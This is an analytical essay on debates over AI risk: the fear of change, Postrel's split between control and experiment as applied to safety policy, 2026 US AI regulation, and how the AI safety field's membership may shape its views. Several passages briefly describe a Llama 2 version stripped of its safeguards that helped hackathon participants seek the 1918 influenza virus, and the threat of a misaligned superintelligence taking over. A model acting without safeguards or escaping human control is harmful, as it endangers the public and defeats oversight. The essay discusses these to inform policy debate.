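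The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the alarm about AI is an old fear of change. After ChatGPT arrived, he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, about his four decades among futurists and their audiences. He had found that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They usually escape that discomfort by dismissing the description as science fiction. ChatGPT, he argued, made this harder by giving them a glimpse of a world in which machines fill many important roles.

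Hanson argued that the future would not share people's present values, with or without AI. Human cultures differ enormously and have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, roughly in step with technological and economic growth. He expects the pace of change to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At 50 times the present rate, a child would live through 900 years' worth of change by age 18. People alive today could then come into conflict with human descendants who have strange values and much more power.

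Hanson compared this with the fear that a single AI will rapidly improve itself, acquire new values and kill everyone. He thought the two futures were similar, except that the AI would be a machine, would change even faster, and would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people it no longer needed. When he asked people why they feared machines with alien values more than humans with alien values, most said that the humans would still share more of what they cared about, but they could hardly explain why.

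A fairly good explanation is that every human culture so far has consisted of people who feel pain, need food and begin life dependent on adults, which limits how different their values can become. A machine may share none of these traits. Two readers also objected that Hanson had left out the most important difference, that everybody dies. One of them wrote that he and many friends welcome new technology in general but not superhuman AI, which fits Toner's picture of the field.

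Hanson's diagnosis fits the familiarity complaint much better. Grace does fear the change itself, and his forecast gives her more reason to. He also concedes that most people would probably have voted against most past changes had they understood them. When people turn against a plan after learning the details, others usually give more weight to their later opinion. Hanson does the reverse because he thinks change has been good on the whole, partly because people didn't know what was coming. He says the public rejected nuclear power fifty years ago after picturing it unusually vividly, and he gives the genetic engineering of humans as a more recent example. He fears that voters will stop AI, then the next big change, until progress ends.

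Hanson's own premises weaken this argument. If values follow technology, people will tend to approve of whatever changes shaped their values, so their gratitude is poor evidence that their ancestors would have been wrong to object. This problem doesn't apply to some benefits, such as lower child mortality, which people of almost any period would have welcomed. His case is strong for changes of that kind and much weaker for changes in how people work, make friends or raise a family.

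### If stability is ending anyway

The economist Tyler Cowen accepts nearly everything Grace says about disruption but still concludes that people should go ahead with AI. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he told his American readers that most of them had spent their whole lives in a bubble "outside of history". The United States had dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical technology had appeared. He argued that AI would be such a technology, and that wars might also end that dominance and safety. He expected these changes to panic many people and disorient the rest, but thought the good would considerably outweigh the bad.

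Cowen mainly compares AI to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw these effects, but anyone replaying history would choose to have the press. Cowen thinks AI's effects are equally hard to foresee, so he recommends "radical agnosticism", treating every specific prediction as unlikely, including extinction. He also suspects that long discussion makes people too gloomy, because describing how a society might be destroyed is much easier than describing how a new one would hold together. He supports practical work on alignment and has funded some.

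Scott Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. He imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People could not predict what it would do, but they would not conclude from this that it was safe.

Alexander considered a better argument that Cowen might have meant, that disasters on this scale are so rare that only strong evidence should make anyone expect one. But how rare they seem depends on what one counts. None of roughly a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a human-like species gave rise to a cleverer one, and says the cleverer species wiped out the older one every time, which suggests a risk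 near 100 percent.

Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. One could list a hundred possibilities for the starship, from scientists to missionaries to an empty hulk, with only one that kills everyone. That wouldn't make the risk 1 percent, because the possibilities aren't equally likely, and a more inventive person could lower the figure by listing more of them. Alexander also rejected treating a danger as zero until someone proves it. He recalled that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors reassured the public that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

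Alexander estimated a 33 percent chance that AI causes human extinction and challenged Cowen to name a number. He added that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. That rule has the same flaw as counting scenarios, because a person who knew nothing about AI couldn't give 50 percent each to extinction, dictatorship and prosperity. Ignorance alone doesn't support any particular figure, so Alexander's 33 percent is only as good as his reasoning, which he doesn't set out in this reply.

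Cowen's agnosticism also counts against his optimism, because if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, he can't know that the good will outweigh the bad. He can point to fire and printing, but only people who survived their inventions can look back on them. A commenter in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* pointed out that engineers can tell in advance that a particular reactor design might melt down, even though nobody could have predicted everything that nuclear power would do to the world. Researchers who warn about misaligned AI claim to have found that kind of fault. The history of printing can't settle whether they're right, because that is a technical question.

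Alexander did not address the part of Cowen's essay most relevant to the familiar world. Cowen imagined a reader asking whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that staying on the ground is no longer possible because stability is ending anyway, so the remaining question is whether people "at least get something" for their trouble. He warned that if Americans refuse AI, they may face just as much upheaval without its benefits, and China may build it instead.

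Even if the familiar world must end, people can still care when and how fast. A tenant whose building will eventually come down would much rather have ten years' notice than one. Nine more years would let a medical student finish her training and practise for a while, and let parents raise a child in a world they know. Cowen's argument is a good reply to this preference only if holding back AI would gain little time, because rival countries would build it almost as soon or because war would bring the upheaval instead. He thinks that is likely, since he sees no prospect of international cooperation. But that is a forecast about governments over the next decade or two, and Cowen had just said that nobody is good at forecasting what follows a radical new technology.

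## Control or experiment in safety policy

In Tyler Cowen's image of a plane that may be unable to land, people can either board or stay on the ground. Governments have many more options with AI. They can license labs, inspect them, limit who gets the most capable models, pay for defences, or just require companies to publish what they know. People now often sort these policies using ideas from a 1998 book that long predates them.

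### Virginia Postrel's two camps

In *The Future and Its Enemies*, the American writer Virginia Postrel divided people by how they want societies to deal with an unknown future. Dynamists favour open-ended experiment. They expect people to try many things, copy what works and drop what doesn't, and they accept that some attempts will fail. Stasists favour stability and control, so they look for one best arrangement and detailed rules that hold everyone to it. Both camps include people from the left and the right. In the 1990s, conservatives worried about national sovereignty joined progressives worried about social justice in opposing the dynamists on trade.

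Dynamists need rules too. Postrel gave five marks of the kind they should want, which Toner lists in her essay. Dynamist rules:

- let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge;
- apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways;
- allow commitments that are credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable;
- protect criticism, competition and feedback;
- provide a framework within which people can set up competing, more specific rules of their own.

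A city that wants quiet nights could limit how much noise any business makes after ten o'clock, or list the trades allowed on each street. A kind of business nobody has thought of yet could open under the noise limit, but under the list its owner would first have to persuade a committee. Postrel's examples of stasist rules include laws against working from home, which are written as if technology and tastes will stay the same.

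### Where safety policy puts control first

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, rejects the usual charge that AI safety advocates oppose technology or risk, and thinks this distinction better explains the hostility to AI safety. But she finds that many advocates assume only top-down control can deal with a sufficiently dangerous technology. She doesn't call the whole field stasist, and she bases her account of its mood on her own experience.

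Her starkest example is Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may be black, a technology that destroys civilisation. He writes that to be able to survive any black ball, humanity would need constant surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before anyone draws the ball. Toner isn't sure whether he meant this as a recommendation. When people ask her for an alternative, she answers that humanity is probably doomed if black balls exist, and that his solution would be bad if they don't. She adds that many dangerous inventions are probably grey, with a risk that depends on how societies handle them. Her first answer concedes a lot, because if only surveillance might save people from a black ball, anyone who expects one has a reason to want it.

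Many people in AI safety have assumed that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, ideally one. They fear a race in which labs close to building superintelligence skip safety precautions because a rival might build it first. A few labs could more easily agree to wait, and a government could more easily inspect them.

The drawback of control is fewer independent attempts. Suppose that each lab has a 30 percent chance of finding a reliable way to align superintelligence and a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Having five independent labs instead of one raises the chance that somebody finds the method from 30 to 83 percent, but also raises the chance that somebody causes a catastrophe from 5 to 23 percent. Experiment works best when successes spread and failures stay local, as with restaurants, but a failure with superintelligence might reach everyone. However, a single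 project that succeeded would hold enormous power. Toner says that most of the "theories of victory" she has heard in the field end with one project building human-level AI, and usually put off the question of what happens next.

In 2023, part of the field sought licensing to prevent a lab from training a catastrophic system before anyone outside had checked its plans. A regulator can refuse a licence in advance, whereas a fine or a lawsuit comes too late if everyone is dead. But under licensing, anyone with a new idea has to convince the regulator first. A small lab with an unusual and safer design might not be able to afford the lawyers, and if the regulator misunderstands what makes AI dangerous, every lab has to work around the same mistake. Toner helped to organise two workshops in August 2023, which concluded that licensing wasn't feasible, at least at the time. That leaves open whether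 it would be worthwhile if regulators became better at measuring danger.

Limits on the spread of capable models are meant to stop misuse. As evidence of that danger, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a hackathon run by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, where participants used AI to look for ways to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The standard version of Llama 2, an openly released model, usually refused to help, but a version altered to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. They could perhaps have found it elsewhere, but more slowly.

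Keeping such models private makes this kind of alteration harder. It also prevents university researchers and small companies from studying the models or adapting them to their own needs. And the delay may be short. Nielsen points out that GPT-3 was huge and very expensive in 2020, but within four years many open models were far better and some cost relatively little to train. Toner would accept some precautions before a company openly releases one of the most advanced models, as a narrow exception to a general preference for openness.

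She expects safety advocates to reply that experiment is no use to people who are dead or powerless. She agrees, and so treats an AI catastrophe as a threat to a dynamic future. She also requires that people keep the power to act, a condition she thinks Postrel takes for granted. An economy of AIs inventing and trading with each other wouldn't count as a dynamic future if humans had no part in it. By the same standard, avoiding catastrophe by handing all power to one government or company wouldn't be a success.

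Toner admits she has no full solution. She favours policies that fit Postrel's rules, such as transparency, protection for whistleblowers and independent audits. Some effective altruists welcomed the argument. Lizka (2025), in *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue*, quotes Toner at length and concludes that people today are far from wise enough to make choices that later generations can't undo. This is a longtermist reason to protect experiment, and it counts against both extinction and a permanent world authority set up to prevent extinction.

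### Institutions built for a slower world

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, soon replied to Toner. He thinks she has found an important part of the dispute, and would move about two thirds of the way from stasis to dynamism. But he argues that the institutions that make progress beneficial were built for a slower, more predictable world, and that governments fall back on clumsy control when change comes too fast for them.

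Manheim starts from the game-theoretic point that people cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other again under the same rules. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year from honest trade, while a company that cheats earns 30 once and loses the trade forever. If they expect to trade for five years, honest trade earns each company 50 and cheating earns 30. If a new technology will wipe out their market in two years, honest trade earns 20, so each does better to cheat. Manheim adds that very rapid change can leave people unable to tell what game they are playing, which is worse than not knowing who will win.

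At least two of Postrel's rules depend on time. One concerns lasting commitments, which are hard to make when nobody knows what the next few years will bring. Another concerns competing sets of rules, which take years to develop and test. An insurer that wanted to charge careless AI labs more, for example, would need a record of accidents. If a new generation of models arrived every six months, two years of records would mostly describe systems that nobody used any more. This practical case for predictability should appeal even to people who don't value a familiar world for its own sake.

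Manheim wants societies to clear the way for housing, energy and transport, and to be extremely cautious with a few technologies that could change many things at once, rather than take everything at a moderate speed. Those few technologies are hard to identify in advance. Manheim himself credits cars, which look like a simple improvement in transport, with helping to start the sexual revolution by letting young people meet out of their neighbours' sight. His distinction is clearest in extreme cases, and superintelligence would be about as extreme as an invention can be if it does what its builders hope.

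Much of Manheim's disagreement with Toner is about pace. If superintelligence took a century to arrive, courts, auditors and insurers could adapt along the way, and he would have much less reason to doubt Postrel's rules. But those rules, which let people act on their own knowledge, would still conflict with his view that whether to build AI smarter than people should be a collective choice, which the least cautious shouldn't be able to make alone. However slowly the technology develops, a lab that sincerely believes its system is safe can't both follow its own judgement and wait for everyone else to agree. Toner's reasons for distrusting central control don't settle which it should do, because she also thinks a single failure could end the experiment for everybody.

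### Keeping both safety and progress

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, proposed "solutionism" in 2023 as a way to avoid choosing between control and experiment. He argued that people who love technology and are tempted to dismiss its dangers should eagerly look for those dangers and solve them, because safety is one of the things progress achieves. Early cars had no seat belts, and many X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation. People learned from such injuries, and later began to test drugs and consumer products before selling them. He recommends handling AI somewhat as America has handled self-driving cars, with research continuing while companies put the cars on the road cautiously and gradually. He fears that an agency demanding proof of safety would stall progress in AI, as he thinks regulators did for decades in nuclear power.

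A reader asked what a solutionist should do if AI will probably kill everyone. Crawford replied that he hadn't written for people who believe that. The question is still the strongest objection to his approach, because he tells developers to look for solutions without saying whether they must wait until they find one. A company that can't make a car safe can leave it in the garage while its engineers keep trying. Most of the dispute about AI is over whether labs should do the same, and people who fully accept solutionism can take either side.

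Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, particularly those that people can use without relying on a central authority. He calls this defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. It resembles the older idea of differential technological development, which Bostrom defines as holding back harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones. How dangerous inventions are can depend on the order in which they arrive. For example, a working missile shield does more good if engineers finish it before many countries have long-range missiles.

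Computer security offers a recent example. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic first released it to about 50 organisations and expanded access to about 200 by June. Organisations with early access can repair their systems before attackers get an equally capable model. This fits Buterin's preference for defence but not his preference for decentralisation, since one company chose who got the model.

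The main difficulty is that attackers can often use the same knowledge as defenders, as with the viruses that carry gene therapies. A model that finds software flaws for a hospital can also help a blackmailer find them. Esvelt has criticised researchers who look for animal viruses that could cause pandemics and publish them ranked by threat, because the list could help someone start a pandemic. In 2001, letters containing anthrax sent to American media and political offices killed five people, and the FBI later concluded that an army biodefence researcher had sent them. Defence may also be impossible in some cases. Better vaccines and software would make it harder for a misaligned superintelligence to attack people, but nobody knows whether they would be enough, since it could invent other weapons.

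Nielsen starts instead with who has a reason to pay for safety. Markets supply it well when a danger is quick and obvious and falls on the customer. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer jets. Markets do worse when the harm is slow or falls on other people. Early refrigerators sometimes leaked ammonia and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These protected the customer but damaged the ozone layer, and the damage took decades to understand and an international treaty to stop. The treaty eventually had the support of DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, which had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier.

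Nielsen expects AI companies to supply the first kind of safety, because customers want systems that behave well. That work may add to the danger, since better-behaved products sell better and help fund more powerful successors. He argues for "wise optimism", which means accepting that the risk of extinction is serious and building whatever safety the market doesn't supply. He wants AI's abilities and safety to be developed together, provided safety keeps up, and calls this "coceleration".

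Companies that make DNA to order already do something like this. Members of an industry consortium carry out about 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis, and they check each order against a database of dangerous pathogens. These checks are easy to evade, and the other fifth of synthesis happens outside the consortium. But Nielsen likes the direction, especially a proposal to keep encrypted records of every order. An independent authority could read the records only if a new disease appeared, using a key much like a search warrant to find out who had ordered its DNA. This would involve less surveillance than the total surveillance Bostrom described, but more oversight than an unregulated market would provide.

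Other tools are further from working. Nielsen considers taxing AI systems according to the harm they might do, but he notes that governments disagree widely even about the damage from carbon dioxide. The Trump administration estimated it at under $10 a tonne and the Biden administration at over $200. Officials would find it much harder to put a price on a kind of harm that has not yet been observed.

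Nielsen's approach depends on people noticing a failure and correcting it in time, as they did with the Comet airliner and with CFCs. That can't work if the first failure of a superintelligence kills everyone. Nielsen admits that the only defence against some technologies may be not to develop them. He also found that societies respond best when they agree on how bad a threat is, and they don't agree about AI. He hasn't decided between a future that embraces superintelligence and one that slows down radically. He writes that he would choose the first if he were confident that AI companies would put safety ahead of growth where the two conflict, but in 2024 he wasn't.

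### A dispute over who checks new models

American policy in 2026 tests whether Postrel's distinction helps anyone choose a policy. In May, after Mythos had alarmed officials, the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance before companies released certain models. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that an economic adviser to the president compared this to the review of new medicines. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June was milder and ruled out mandatory licensing. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Security agencies use a classified test to decide which models qualify.

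Two days later Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law with binding duties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest AI developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, disclose the results of their risk assessments before releasing a model, and let independent auditors check their compliance every six months. Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million per day. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI.

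The order does badly on Postrel's rules, although it looks like the dynamist choice because nobody has to take part. A developer can't plan around a secret threshold, and outsiders can't criticise it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the government also helps choose which partners get early access, without stated criteria. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* raises the possibility that companies that want government contracts may also feel obliged to take part. In October the administration had still not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions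 About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) treated the result as de facto licensing.

The draft law is more coercive but closer to what Postrel wanted. Companies could write different safety plans, outsiders could compare them, and auditors would make the companies' promises more credible. The distinction between control and experiment is useful here because it helps us judge a policy by whether people can understand, criticise and improve on it, rather than by whether it is voluntary.

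Postrel's distinction is less helpful on the question of state laws. The three-year freeze would stop states from trying their own rules, which is plainly stasist. In November Trahan proposed instead that the FRONTIER Act, a later bill by her and Obernolte, should set only a minimum, so that states could adopt stronger protections. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes this wording as the central dispute. Trahan's proposal sounds like the room for competing rules that Postrel recommends. But a company that trains one model for the whole country may have to build it to the strictest state's standard, which would then apply in effect to every state. A dynamist could reasonably support either version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill after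 Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte.

The distinction between control and experiment also doesn't settle how much danger justifies secrecy. Suppose a lab discovers that its new model can break into most hospital networks. If it publishes the full results before release, it warns hospitals and criminals at the same time. It would be much better to give hospitals a confidential month to repair their systems, provided that officials used the month for that purpose. Someone who expects such models to be rare might accept publication and audits, but someone who expects one every few months has good reason to want the month's delay required by law, along with public rules about who gets early access.

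## How membership and way of life may tilt the field's judgement

Some critics think that people's views of how dangerous AI will be depend partly on whom they spend time with. They say the AI safety field attracts an unusual kind of person, rewards alarm, and encourages a way of life that leaves its members out of touch with what most people value.

### Living by human values

In July 2023 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI posted a thread that he said was "coming from a place of love". He wished alignment researchers would put more effort into understanding and living by the many values people hold. Many of them seemed to him to live "highly out-of-distribution lives". In machine learning, "out-of-distribution" describes data unlike the data a model was trained on. He thought their ideals rejected much of what human values have to offer, and that other people noticed this.

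Achiam also had a technical worry, that many alignment researchers didn't know what they were trying to protect. He thought this was why their research plans seemed vague. Alignment researchers often argue that an AI without human values would kill everyone, so he thought they ought to know what those values are. He asked whether they wanted to protect present-day tastes, the human body or existing political beliefs, and what would count as free if they wanted people to stay free to change all of these, since people's opinions depend so heavily on how they came to hold them. He expected researchers to reply that they had to stop AI from killing everyone first, and called that reply the "ultimate cop out".

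Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave more or less that reply in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* and denied that it was a cop-out. He said he was "fighting for the ability to make those choices later", which requires people to stay alive and in control. He argued that people disagree about values and don't understand even their own very well, so a well-meant but mistaken description of them could do permanent harm if built into a powerful AI. He also thinks researchers can work out how to give an AI any chosen values before anyone decides which to choose, and that the AI could then help decide. He added that Eliezer Yudkowsky had written at length about human values sixteen years earlier. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should aim for what people would choose together if they knew more and had time to think.

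The reply works well when the threat is extinction. Firefighters don't need to know which books a family likes best before they put out the fire. It works less well if everyone survives but AI gradually changes what they want. Suppose a man talks to an AI companion every evening, and after five years he prefers it to his wife. Nobody forced him, but a researcher who wants people to keep control of their choices has to decide whether this was his choice. Achiam was asking about cases like this, and researchers can't postpone all of them if AI is already influencing people.

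Neither man showed that a researcher's private life affects her work. A childless architect can design a good school if she talks to teachers and watches children. She is more likely to make mistakes about things she doesn't think to ask about, and alignment researchers could make similar mistakes about friendship or family life. But some people in the field do think about these things, as Katja Grace did in her list of what she would miss after AI.

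Jason Crawford, the advocate of solutionism, complained about the mood of effective altruism. In *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, he wrote that effective altruists hope for a glorious technological future but mostly focus on what might go wrong, and that "Frankly, it's exhausting." A reader answered that a subject can be exhausting and still be the best thing to work on. Crawford later explained that he had meant only to describe why people were turning against effective altruism, not to argue against concern about existential risk. Still, if cheerful people find the field exhausting and leave, those who stay will be gloomier on average, whatever the evidence about AI.

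### Who joins

Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and 50 find it convincing. If those 50 go to work in AI safety, a later survey of the field will find almost everyone worried, even though 950 of the students were not persuaded. The agreement within the field would then be weak evidence that the argument is good. But expertise can also produce agreement. Nearly all epidemiologists think pandemics are dangerous, and most people would trust their judgement. To distinguish the effect of selection from that of expertise, researchers would have to question people before they joined the field, or give the same arguments to people with no prior interest in them.

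Most of the available data describe people who have already joined. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a poll of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* adds a parallel poll of about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. The company recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible participant. The polls probably missed people who rarely read those sites or who dislike surveys.

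Men outnumbered women almost nine to one among the alignment researchers, and most respondents were under 30. Only four called themselves conservative. On a questionnaire about moral values, both groups scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism, which covers respect for authority, loyalty to the group and concern for social stability. This partly supports the complaint that the field barely notices the value of a familiar world, because people who care little for tradition might overlook how much it matters to others. But someone can want to keep a friendship or a town without respecting authority. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, for example, loved his old eraser but might also have scored low on traditionalism.

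The membership of LessWrong is similarly unusual. *From paperclips to bombs*, an essay on how discussion of AI risk has changed, reports that 56.5 percent of the forum's users are in computing and 67.1 percent are atheists. Nearly 64 percent accept consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Consequentialists are more likely than other people to accept calculations in which a small cut in existential risk outweighs a large loss today. A field with more religious believers, or more people who think some duties don't depend on results, might weigh a delayed cure differently even if its members agreed about the danger.

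Worry alone doesn't seem to explain who joins the field. Transformer cites a 2025 report in which women were over twice as concerned about AI as men. If general worry about AI brought people into the field, it should have many more women than it does. Something else, perhaps a liking for mathematics and abstract argument, must strongly affect who joins. Nor does a shared background lead everyone to the same conclusions. In Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Clara Collier observes that effective altruism and progress studies, a movement that looks for ways to speed up human progress, both come from a milieu of "California techies crossed with wonky economists". Yet Crawford, who belongs to the progress studies movement, finds effective altruism's outlook exhausting.

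A forecasting tournament in 2022 came closer to separating the effect of selection from the effect of argument. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic and existential risks. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was still below 1 percent, while the AI experts' was about 3 percent.

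The gap suggests that people who didn't choose to work on AI find the arguments less convincing even after months of discussion, but it doesn't show who is right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. The experts' estimate is also well below the 10 percent or more that some leading figures in AI safety give, so the tournament doesn't support those higher estimates either.

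Asking people in AI safety what convinced them won't show how much their agreement reflects the strength of the arguments and how much it reflects who chose to join. A commenter on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* offered to share a 70-person survey that asked, in effect, "what converted you". Its answers could show which arguments persuade the people who join, but would leave out everyone who heard the same arguments, thought of a good objection and worked elsewhere.

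### What earns status

People may also exaggerate a danger because their colleagues admire those who take it seriously. In such a field, a young researcher who finds a new way for AI to go wrong gets a grant and a conference invitation, while one who finds that an old fear was mistaken gets little attention. One could test this by sending grant-makers two versions of the same proposal, one with alarming expected results and the other with reassuring ones. If grant-makers funded the alarming version more often, that would be good evidence of a tilt. None of the studies discussed here ran such a test.

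In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied how the field sustains itself through four activities: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other. Their opening example is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, picks a career with the group's help and takes a job at an AI company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same community's forums. Her friends, career and evidence all come from that community, so she has few chances to meet someone who is both well informed and unconvinced.

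Ahmed and her co-authors also describe the money behind this system, including large grants in 2022 from a fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that year. Their study makes it easier to see how an error could spread from a forum to a company and then to a government. But they set out to describe one community in depth and did not examine others at length, so readers can't tell how unusual it is. Medical students, for example, also join societies, read the same textbooks and take career advice from people who share their beliefs. To show that the safety field is worse than other fields at correcting mistakes, someone would need to compare how long mistaken claims survive in each.

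The field's independence from universities may make correction harder. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its problems. On LessWrong, moderators check each newcomer's first contributions, and readers vote posts up or down. Established users' votes count for more, so people whose views did well in the past have more influence over which views do well now. The voting rules alone don't show whether this protects good arguments from a careless crowd or shields old opinions from good arguments.

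Interviews give a better idea of what members themselves think is wrong. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, choosing them partly for variety and seniority and partly because he could easily reach them. Nine criticised the field's reliance on theoretical argument, and eight thought it too insular. Four said that many members don't think enough for themselves. One of these, Alex Turner, worried about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers, and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without realising it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists preferred to work with people who saw things their way.

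McLean warns readers not to treat his interviews as a scientific survey. He approached members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, but none was available, and several of the people he did interview criticised it. He also didn't put every point to everyone, so if four people raised a problem, the other thirteen may never have thought about it. The interviews also contain evidence against strict conformity. Seven of the experts broadly accepted the story of a misaligned AI taking over, but two rejected it, and McLean found more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected. Many criticised their colleagues under their own names, which suggests they didn't expect dissent to ruin them.

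Expressing alarm doesn't always bring status either. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public outreach and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words. The episode shows that the field punishes violent language, though a calm claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone might still earn respect for the person who makes it.

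### Fear

Frightened people often look for signs of danger and find them. Fear can also make people avoid a subject, so it doesn't always raise their estimate of a risk. Gretta Duleba describes both reactions in *For every ailment under the sun*, a speech for an audience that included people who thought AI catastrophe very possible. She found it hard to look at the possible end of humanity "without crumpling", and said it was easy to panic or to look away. A person who looks away may never estimate a probability, or may settle on a low one because it is less upsetting.

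Researchers could test whether fear inflates the field's estimates by measuring students' anxiety before they have heard much about AI, giving them all the same arguments, and seeing whether the anxious ones end up with higher estimates. AE Studio's survey did not follow people over time in this way. It found that alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions strongly. The company suggested that this sensitivity might help explain why they took up the subject, but years of thinking about extinction could also make a calm person anxious.

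The finding on neuroticism may not be reliable. In the 2018 *EA Survey*, a poll of effective altruists, men scored lower on neuroticism than the general public. The survey describes the links between personality and the causes people favoured as "only small". Not all effective altruists are alignment researchers, but AE Studio also sampled effective altruists, and its result differs enough from the survey's to warrant caution about both.

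AE Studio did find some connection between temperament and opinion. A computer program predicted the alignment researchers' answers about AI from their scores on the personality and values questionnaires, and did significantly better than chance. More than 60 percent of the researchers favoured pausing or dramatically slowing AI, and the best predictor of that view was how much they valued liberty. If fear were the main cause, one would expect the best predictor to be neuroticism. The leaders of alignment organisations were also very optimistic by temperament, which fits poorly with one of Katja Grace's readers' worry that the community was becoming "temperamentally pessimistic".

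The survey's results on risk don't show whether the field is unusually cautious. Fewer than 15 percent of either group had a strong taste for risk, and AE Studio described attitudes to risk as fairly tepid, but it gave no comparable figure for the public. Both groups also had very low discount rates, which means they would wait a long time for a slightly larger sum of money. This result bears most directly on the complaint that the field undervalues present goods, because someone who happily waits for her own money may find it easy to tell other people to wait for a new medicine. But answers about money are weak evidence of how a researcher would treat the claim of a patient who expects to die within a year and can't wait.

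Ahmed has suggested that the field creates its own sense of emergency. The notes to a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe a community that lives on "its own spiral of reproduced urgency", much of it rooted in American fear that China will build human-level AI first. For example, a forecaster might shorten her timeline, a funder might respond by demanding quicker results, and other forecasters might take the rush as a sign that something is close. But progress at AI companies would also make everyone hurry. If there were a spiral, urgency would keep growing even when new models disappointed people, and nobody has measured that well.

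### The cost of changing one's mind

A person may join the field for good reasons and later find it hard to leave. *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a forum post, describes an AI safety researcher who had become fairly sure that alignment would be solved without special effort. When he told people this, they would ask whether he was more than 99 percent certain, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the other 1 percent. The post agrees that 1 percent of something huge is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps 100 times less important. It adds that members of the field should be "socially-allowed to step back from pushing the boulder".

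Suppose a researcher once thought disaster was almost certain, and that her project would cut the risk by a tenth, or about ten percentage points. If she now puts the risk at 1 percent, the same project would cut it by a tenth of a point. Her colleagues can rightly say that this still amounts to 8 million lives out of 8 billion. But she now has to compare the project with other work, such as preventing AI from helping dictators or protecting AI systems that might be able to suffer. The question about the last 1 percent makes it easy to skip that comparison, because almost nobody can honestly claim to be 99 percent sure.

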